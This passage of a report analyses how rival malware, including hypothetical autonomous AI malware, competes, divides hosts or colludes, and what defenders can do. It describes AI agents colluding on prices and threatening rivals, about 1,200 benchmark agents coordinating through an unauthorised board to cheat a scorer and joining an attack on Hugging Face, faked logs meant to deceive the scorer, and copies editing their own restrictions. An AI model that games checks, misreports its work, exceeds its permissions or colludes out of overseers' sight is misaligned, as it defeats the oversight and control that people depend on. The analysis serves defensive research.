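Espionage groups have made similar arrangements. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* describes how a group it calls Earth Estries entered the network of a Southeast Asian government agency in January 2025. Two months later, Earth Estries installed malware there that reported to a server linked to another group, Earth Naga. Trend Micro knew of no earlier case of one China-aligned group installing another's malware inside a victim's network. It suspects that only a small circle gets such access, because each partner risks exposing the other.

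### Why these partners didn't fight

Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk each supplied something the others lacked, and one program's success made the others more valuable. By contrast, botnets that flood targets with traffic sell the same service to the same customers and use the same bandwidth. Cryptocurrency miners on the same device split a fixed amount of processing power.

A miner with a host to itself and a 1% chance of losing it each day can expect 100 days' full income. If a second miner takes half the processor and, by attracting attention, raises that chance to 2%, each can expect the equivalent of 25 days' full income, or 50 in total. A truce that leaves both in place therefore halves the host's value.

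The two miners would do better to divide the hosts than to share them. If they shared 100 hosts, each would earn 2,500, but if each had 50 to itself, each would earn 5,000. Systems that use a host lightly and for different needs can share it, but heavy users of the same resource have a reason to agree on who gets which hosts. An agreement to divide hosts is also easier to check than one to share them, because any sign of one miner on the other's hosts is a breach.

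### A merger under pressure

Bitter rivals have also merged. SpyEye competed with ZeuS, then the leading malware for stealing from bank accounts, and removed it from a computer before installing itself. In October 2010, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010), SpyEye's author announced that he had received ZeuS's source code for free and would support its customers. He offered them 30% off SpyEye and promised to combine the two programs. The US Justice Department later gave a similar account in a statement quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2016), alleging that the handover took place that November.

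Police pressure probably did more to bring about the handover of ZeuS to SpyEye's author than any competition between the two programs on infected computers. The FBI had tied ZeuS to thefts of more than $70 million, and arrests were under way. ZeuS's author had a reason to hand over a product that had become dangerous to own, and SpyEye's author gained a customer base.

SpyEye's author told customers that his former rival, the creator of ZeuS, had deleted the ZeuS code and left the business. But according to CERT-FR, a criminal group working with ZeuS's creator went on to run a later version, GameOver ZeuS, until the FBI took down its servers in 2014. SpyEye's author was no more trustworthy. When other criminals made unauthorised copies of his program, he boasted that the leaked version contained a backdoor and that he had activated it to take over the computers they had infected.

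The merger combined two products and their customer lists, but each customer still ran a separate botnet. Autonomous malware systems could merge more completely, since one could take over the other's hosts, but the operator giving up the hosts would have to trust the other operator to pay.

### What a deal between autonomous systems would need

Rival systems can strike a deal only if each recognises the other, can communicate with it, can check that it complies, and expects to lose something by cheating. Criminals and spies can meet more of these conditions than malware running alone can.

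| Need | Criminal operators | Allied spy groups | Malware without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Forum names, supplier labels | Known partners | Guesses from a program's code and behaviour |
| Communication | Forums, private messages | Private channels | Messages left where the rival might look |
| Checking | Counts of installations, but not of other tenants | Some view of the shared network | Inspection of the rival's files and activity |
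| Cost of cheating | Lost customers, exposure | Lost access, exposure | Retaliation by surviving copies |

A system would have difficulty recognizing its partners, because several operators can use the same program. According to Trend Micro, ShadowPad, the malware that Earth Estries installed for Earth Naga, has circulated among China-aligned groups since 2019. A system that had agreed to leave one operator's copy alone might later encounter an identical copy whose operator had agreed to nothing. Partners could prove their identities with digital signatures, but only if they had exchanged keys beforehand.

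Software might be better than people at checking whether a partner will keep a deal, because a program with administrator rights can read a rival's files, perhaps including its model and standing instructions. But the files on one host show only what that copy will do now. Its operator may send new instructions later, and a copy that queries a model elsewhere leaves less to inspect.

Anthropic notes that AI agents entering a market have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Criminals have no courts either, but they build reputations on forums, and repeat business gives them a reason to protect those reputations. The records that support these dealings can also help police end them. Police identified customers of the Smokeloader installation service from a seized database and made five arrests, according to SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install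 Botnet*.

For malware on its own, the remaining deterrent to cheating is retaliation. The heavy rival described earlier takes 40% of a host's value without shortening its life, so sharing the host is worth 60 to the incumbent. With the same costs as before, a surprise attack is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 61% of the time and a surviving rival never responds. If every survivor strikes back and succeeds 70% of the time, the attack must succeed more than 81% of the time. Copies on other hosts could raise that threshold further, but only if they learned who had attacked. Cheating is therefore safest when the attacker strikes every copy at once, so the hardest rival to betray is one with copies the attacker can't find.

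### Collusion without a private channel

AI agents can quickly reach agreements when they compete over prices rather than hosts. In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where all bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to make the most profit for itself. Sellers in such a market normally have a reason to undercut one another until almost no profit remains.

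Anthropic gave some groups of agents a private channel, and they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Dividing niches would suit two miners, and the public list shows that agents may not need to talk to reach such a deal. But the agents could also use the list to check on one another. If one cut its price, the others could see it at once and respond in the next round. Malware has no such list. A system could mark the hosts it claims, but a hostile rival or an investigator could also use any mark that a partner can read.

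### Why copies might make peace or attack together

Rival operators may well build on the same open-weight model, since only a few will be among the best available at any time. Their systems would then tend to reason alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation between such agents. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

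Similarity can also favour cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave AI agents a score for how similar they were to the other player. The agents typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but began to cooperate as the score rose. To see why, suppose a common scoring scheme in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability k, cooperating earns 3k points on average and defecting earns k + 5(1 − k). Cooperating is better when k exceeds 5/7, about 71%.

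An agent that follows causal decision theory would still defect, however similar its opponent, because it ignores what its choice reveals about the other's.

Similar agents tend to make the same choice, so one rarely attacks while the other holds back, but their similarity doesn't determine whether they end up at peace or at war. Copies that notice their likeness may all hold back, as Anthropic's agents perhaps did in their truces, or they may all decide to strike first. Suppose a stronger open-weight model comes out and two malware systems built on its predecessor each expect the other to upgrade first. Both could decide to attack before their rival grows stronger, and do so on the same day.

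Identical reasoning also makes it harder to divide hosts, because the two systems must make different choices. Copies asked to pick half the devices might pick the same half. They need some difference to break the tie, and an obvious one is order of arrival, with the system already on a host keeping it. The Toronto worm's copies follow a similar rule among themselves. If rival systems adopted it too, arriving first would bring an advantage without any evictions. The rule would fail wherever a newcomer could gain by acting as if it hadn't detected the incumbent.

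Two systems built on the same model may still not be similar enough to cooperate. Rival operators will give their systems different goals, and an operator can retrain a model or have it exaggerate how similar it is. Training can also push a model towards both collusion and aggression. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes versions of Claude that formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

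### 1,200 agents on one message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated on a larger scale than any experiment had tested. The company was running tens of thousands of them through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on the model library Hugging Face.

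Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible. They started looking for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One agent set up the board, and within a few hours more than 50 were using it. By 11 July, 533 agents had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. They mainly wanted clues about how the benchmark's scoring worked.

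The agents developed a structure that no human had given them. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed the work on. The agents used terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid damaging each other's work on shared systems. METR reports that coordination still sometimes broke down into conflict.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, sometimes by pointing out that the agents' scores were already lost.

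The agents had much less reason to compete than rival malware would, because they came from one developer and a method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. The incident is strong evidence that agents can find each other, exchange messages and divide up work without permission, but weak evidence that they would do so with a rival whose success meant their own failure.

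It also gives a system less reason to trust a partner's records. The agents worked out how to make a log show one action while they carried out another, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The examples were small tests intended to deceive the scorer, but a malware system could use the same ability to fake proof that it was keeping a deal.

Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have coordinated in the same way as OpenAI's agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the copies using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

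### When sharing is likelier than elimination

Two malware systems are more likely to share a device than fight over it when the newcomer uses little that the incumbent needs, or gives the incumbent more than it takes. A program that copies passwords could run beside one that sends spam without either needing to detect the other. Paid access can extend sharing to more harmful programs, including ransomware, if the partners agree on who goes first. So far, the partners in such deals have been people, who could bargain and collect money. Malware acting alone might trade stolen passwords or processing time for access, but there is no known case of this.

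When both systems use the same resource heavily, dividing the hosts is better for them than sharing or fighting, as long as there are enough hosts for each. Such a division is probably the most cooperation that autonomous rivals could manage without help from their operators, since it needs only a simple rule and a way to detect trespassers. But a system can gain by breaking the rule whenever it expects to destroy most of its rival's copies in one attack.

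One system is therefore most likely to eliminate another when they compete for graphics cards that can hold only one model, unclaimed cards are scarce, and the operators are not in contact. Even then, a rival with enough hidden copies might be able to force the incumbent to divide the cards when it would otherwise have refused.

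## Is one dominant system worse than many rivals, and what can defenders do?

A single dominant system could mount a larger attack than any of several rivals, but police would have only one operator to pursue, and one mistake in its code might stop it everywhere. Rival systems do extra damage by fighting and are harder to remove all at once, though the fighting helps defenders notice them.

### One operator or ten

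Suppose malware has infected a million devices. An operator who controls all of them can send ten times as much traffic to a website as an operator who controls a tenth of them. This matters because a website's protection fails when traffic exceeds some limit. Ten operators with a tenth of the devices each could match the larger attack only by attacking the same target at the same time, perhaps because one customer had hired them all.

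For attacks that destroy data, concentration may change how often losses occur and how large each one is more than it changes the average loss. Suppose one million devices are infected, and every operator has a 5% chance each year of wiping the devices it holds. A single operator has a 5% chance of wiping all one million. If ten operators hold 100,000 devices each and decide independently, the chance that at least one wipes its devices is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The average loss is 50,000 devices a year in both cases.

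A single operator is more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of devices lost. For example, if every hospital in a region lost its records at once, none could take the others' patients. Ten rival operators are more dangerous if a destructive worm can also spread to devices the others control, because any one of them could then wipe all million devices. The average loss would rise to about 400,000 devices.

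Fighting between rival malware systems adds damage that a settled monopoly mostly avoids. They search the same networks, crash devices while removing each other and flood each other's servers. Bystanders can suffer too, as Spamhaus did when Warezov's operators diverted Storm's attack onto it. But to stay dominant, even an operator with a monopoly has to keep searching for newcomers.

Rival systems are easier to detect than a single dominant one, since an owner who notices a noisy newcomer may also remove a quiet incumbent. Researchers can also learn what other malware is in circulation from the lists of competitors each rival tries to remove. If one system dominates, defenders have only its behavior to learn, which helps if that behavior leaves traces.

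A takedown is simpler when there is one operator to arrest and one set of servers to seize. But how the malware receives its orders may matter more than the number of operators. Mozi kept running after its operators were arrested because it had no command server, and the Toronto worm spreads its reasoning across infected machines, so no single shutdown would stop it.

A single flaw is also more likely to disable one dominant system than many rivals. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that an accidental kill switch halted the WannaCry attack after seven hours. Identical copies of a worm all share such a flaw, but ten separately written worms probably would not. A worm whose copies rewrite parts of their own code would gradually lose this weakness.

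The worst case for defenders is therefore probably a single quiet system with no central servers and with copies that differ from one another. It could mount the largest attack without the weaknesses that usually come with a monopoly.

### Expert estimates of the damage

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated the harm from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They put the damage from two 2017 worms at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and roughly $10 billion for NotPetya. Worst-case versions of either might have cost about $100 billion.

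They think the main obstacle to building such a worm is developing an "elite exploit". This is an attack on software used by more than 10 million systems, and it gives the attacker a high level of control without the victim doing anything. In mid-2025, they asked 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to imagine that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months using publicly downloadable AI models with no safeguards.

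In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about three and a half times the figure without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among the superforecasters.

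Halstead and Righetti find the lower figure in each pair implausible because it is about ten times what the history of worms implies. They put more weight on a separate calculation covering only the first large attack, which gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of browser flaws from which an earlier model had produced only two. Halstead and Righetti now think forecasts that the scenario would arrive around 2030 look conservative. This makes the scenario more relevant but doesn't change its estimated damage.

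The estimates leave out most of the malware in this history, including worms that build botnets, worms that do harm only by clogging networks, and worms that can decide to change their own code after release. They also don't model rivalry, so they can't show whether one dominant system would cost more than several rivals.

They do suggest that the number of capable operators matters. Halstead and Righetti calculate the chance of an attack in the same way as the 40% above, so each additional group able and willing to attack raises it. Some of their respondents also thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage accidentally through poor targeting. Many amateur rivals could therefore be more dangerous than one careful criminal who wants the devices to keep earning money.

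### Does competition breed more dangerous malware?

Competition could also make malware worse over time. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that this would happen to any AI that could obtain its own computing power, copy itself and adapt to avoid removal. He drew on AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans.

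Segerie argues that such a system would be hard to eliminate because one surviving copy can restart the spread. Copies that are better at obtaining resources and escaping removal leave more descendants. In a simulation of evolution that he cites, programs evolved to play dead to avoid elimination. He expects selection to act on goals as well, so copies that put their own survival first would become common whatever the original was meant to do. He estimated a 60% chance that a fully adaptive system would start a gradual and irreversible loss of human control.

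A commenter on the essay argued that such systems would operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find and stop them. In the commenter's view, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories to remain a serious threat, despite having far less computing power, and growing would make them easier to detect.

This argument is a good answer to the fear that escaped AI will overpower everyone else, but it is less useful for predicting which malware wins. Rival worms operate at the same fringes, so one can dominate the others while remaining far behind the laboratories. It also doesn't need to do its own research if it can install each new open-weight model. The laboratories' lead would still help defenders, who could use stronger models against the worm.

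One philosophical objection is that humans do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to develop and sell, and can reject those that behave selfishly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly expects that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

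This reassurance doesn't cover autonomous malware, which takes computing power without permission. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision as computer viruses do, could pose a grave danger. They add that most computer viruses lack the variation that selection needs, and that intelligent systems might plan their own changes instead of evolving blindly. But a worm that can plan its own changes could use them to become harder to remove.

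When operators still choose which malware to release, its development is closer to dog breeding. The results can still be dangerous, since breeders have produced fighting dogs, and criminals choose features such as the "bot killer" because customers will pay for them.

The newest version of the selection argument is Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper on evolvable AI, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which had researchers involved in the work, summarised it as a warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controlling replication and changing selection pressures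 so that deception no longer gives AI systems an advantage.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects much of their case but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that arms races rarely end in one side's permanent victory. If malware followed that pattern, selection would often favour programs that did little harm to their hosts, and a lasting monopoly would be unlikely.

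### Selection inside a monopoly

If one system eliminated its rivals, selection could continue among its own copies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the experiment with inherited prompts, gives a small example. In one version, the agents answered arithmetic problems, paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced, and disappeared if they ran out of money. After 25 rounds, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs.

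The rewritten prompts still varied in ways that selection could act on. Across the runs, the agents' average output roughly halved and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Long answers tended to be more accurate, so selection for short ones also lowered accuracy. A malware monopoly might likewise lose traits its operator valued if those traits slowed copying.

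The experiment's designers built variation into every new prompt, so it doesn't show that a monopoly must evolve. An operator could make copies refuse to run altered code, though this would make the malware less adaptable. Without that protection, copies that ignored the rules against attacking one another could multiply and displace those that obeyed, eventually splitting the dominant system into rivals.

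Selection within a monopoly would probably take time. If one copy in a million changes in a way that lets its descendants grow faster than the rest by 0.01 per day, they would need almost four years to reach half the population. With an advantage of 0.05 per day, they would need about nine months. No leading botnet is known to have kept its position for a year, so this selection would matter mainly if the advantage was large or the monopoly lasted much longer than any so far.

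Selection would also favour different traits under a monopoly. Skill at evicting rivals and resisting eviction would matter less, and escaping the notice of owners and security companies would matter more. Ending the rivalry could therefore leave defenders with malware that is less aggressive but harder to find.

### Turning the rivalry to defenders' advantage

Defenders already learn from the contest by reading removal lists and watching which programs displace others on decoy devices. They might also exploit how malware avoids its own copies. The Toronto worm skips hosts that another copy has infected, so a clean device that looked infected might escape attack. The disguise would work only against copies of that worm that still used the same recognition rule, and it might even attract a rival looking for other malware to remove.

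Malware that blocks later infections can also protect a device from worse malware, as Adylkuzz did against WannaCry. Leaving it in place for that protection would be reckless, because its operator can remove the block or change what the malware does at any time. The owner can get the same protection by removing the malware and then fixing the weakness that let it in.

Boudry expects that people will need docile AIs to hunt down feral ones. People have already tried something similar with ordinary worms that spread in order to clean and repair devices.

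### Worms released to do good

Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in July 2003, but many computers still lacked it when the Blaster worm struck in August. About a week later, another worm called Welchia, or Nachi, began entering computers through the same flaw and trying to remove Blaster. According to eWEEK, it then tried to install Microsoft's patch, and it was set to delete itself in 2004. But it also searched for other computers to infect, and it could cause as much network trouble as Blaster.

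The US Navy's experience shows why an owner might not want such help. Its main network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. Staff were preparing to install Microsoft's patch but were still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that Welchia then brought web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), Captain Chris Christopher, an official responsible for the network, said Welchia had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

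Welchia also temporarily crippled the system that the US State Department used to screen visa applicants, according to *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea, but a second version of Welchia appeared early the next year. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* describes it as repairing some versions of Windows and removing files left by Mydoom. These accounts record disruption but not how many computers Welchia repaired, so they don't show whether it prevented more harm than it caused.

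Later protective worms caused fewer visible problems. Wifatch, which Symantec described in 2015, infected tens of thousands of routers and similar devices, removed other malware and left messages urging owners to change their passwords. Hajime, discovered in 2016, displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Researchers found no attack component in Hajime.

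Device owners could not hold Hajime's author to that claim, because the author could have sent an attack component to every device later. Its locks also stopped protecting a device once the device restarted, yet the worm itself survived for years after its developers stopped attending to it. A protective worm built around an AI model would raise the same problems, and its copies might also change their own instructions.

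Good intentions don't make such a release legal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both depend largely on whether someone had permission to access a computer. A worm's author can't get permission for every computer it infects, and the worm soon reaches countries with different laws. The author may also be held responsible for outages like the Navy's.

Police can sometimes obtain legal authority, which a volunteer lacks, to remove malware from other people's computers. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. The FBI tested the effects of a deletion command that the malware already recognised, then sent it, and released nothing that spread between computers.

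### Repairing one's own network

Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. An organisation that did this on its own network would avoid most of Welchia's problems. It could give the system a list of permitted machines, test repairs on copies of those machines, choose a quiet time and undo any repair that caused trouble. Its staff would also know whom to call when something stopped working.

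But the owner wouldn't need the system to copy itself, because an administrator can already reach the organisation's machines. One central program could test them all without leaving copies that someone would later have to find. The useful part of the Toronto design is its ability to discover how several small weaknesses combine into a route through the network. Some of the worm's copies edited their own restrictions, so the network, not the repair program, should enforce limits on where that program can go.

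Finding weaknesses also achieves little if they go unrepaired for months. Guan and colleagues call for automatic checks that a repair works, and for forecasts of how long repairs will take. Their worm spread more slowly than a conventional worm, which repeats a fixed attack at full speed, so it left more time to respond. They expect that extra time to shrink as models become faster. They also recommend dividing networks into sections and checking every request for access, which limits how far either an incumbent or its rivals can spread from one compromised machine.

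Defenders could get a head start if AI companies gave them new models early. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about a policy under which large software companies and vetted security researchers would use an unrestricted model for four months before its open-weight release. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk of a major worm compared with immediate release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so many systems to repair.

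### What a takedown leaves behind

Removing an incumbent frees its devices, and a competitor can take them if they are still vulnerable, as Aisuru apparently did after police acted against Rapper Bot. The population model shows how much this can speed up a rival. In the earlier example, system X held 70% of hosts and a newcomer, Y, needed about six months to grow from one host in a million to one in a hundred. Suppose police remove X overnight and owners repair some share of all devices at the same moment:

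| Share of devices repaired | Y's initial growth per day | Time for Y to reach one host in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 23 days |
| 50% | 0.15 | 61 days |
| 70% | 0.05 | About six months |
| 80% | 0 | Y cannot grow |

With no repairs, the takedown makes Y grow eight times as fast as before. Repairing 70% of devices only returns Y to its earlier growth rate, because X had been occupying that many. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning holds whenever the two systems infect the same devices. It doesn't apply to pairs like Hajime and Mozi, which mostly infected different devices.

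Repairs should therefore be ready before police seize an incumbent's servers, or at least begin the same day. Advising owners to restart their devices can backfire if nobody has fixed the weakness, since a restart may remove both the incumbent and the lock it used to keep rivals out. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked reinfection. But the Justice Department warned that restarting a router would undo the block and leave the router vulnerable unless its owner took further steps.

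Waiting for repairs also lets the botnet keep attacking. If the attacks are severe, an early takedown can be worthwhile even when rivals will take over the devices, especially if several small operators split them and none can launch as large an attack. Police can make a takedown more likely to succeed by acting at the same time against the rivals most likely to take over, as they did in March 2026, though this can't stop newcomers.

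Internet providers are often better able than owners to fix devices. Few people know how to update a security camera, but Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers while Mirai was spreading in 2016. Defenders also need to time the disclosure of a weakness carefully, since revealing how Kimwolf got into home networks slowed it but also gave its competitors the method.

Product rules can reduce the number of vulnerable devices before any contest begins. Since April 2024, Britain has banned manufacturers from selling most connected consumer products with the same default password on every unit, the weakness behind much of Mirai's spread. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring manufacturers, from December 2027, to sell products with secure settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Neither law repairs the cameras and television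 boxes already in people's homes, so providers will have to protect or disconnect many of these until their owners replace them.

Seizing servers would do little against malware that needs no operator, which makes repair even more important. But if such malware depends on data-centre processors, defenders have an advantage they lack with cameras. Those processors belong to cloud companies, universities and businesses with technical staff, who can measure how heavily each one is working and take an infected machine offline for repair.
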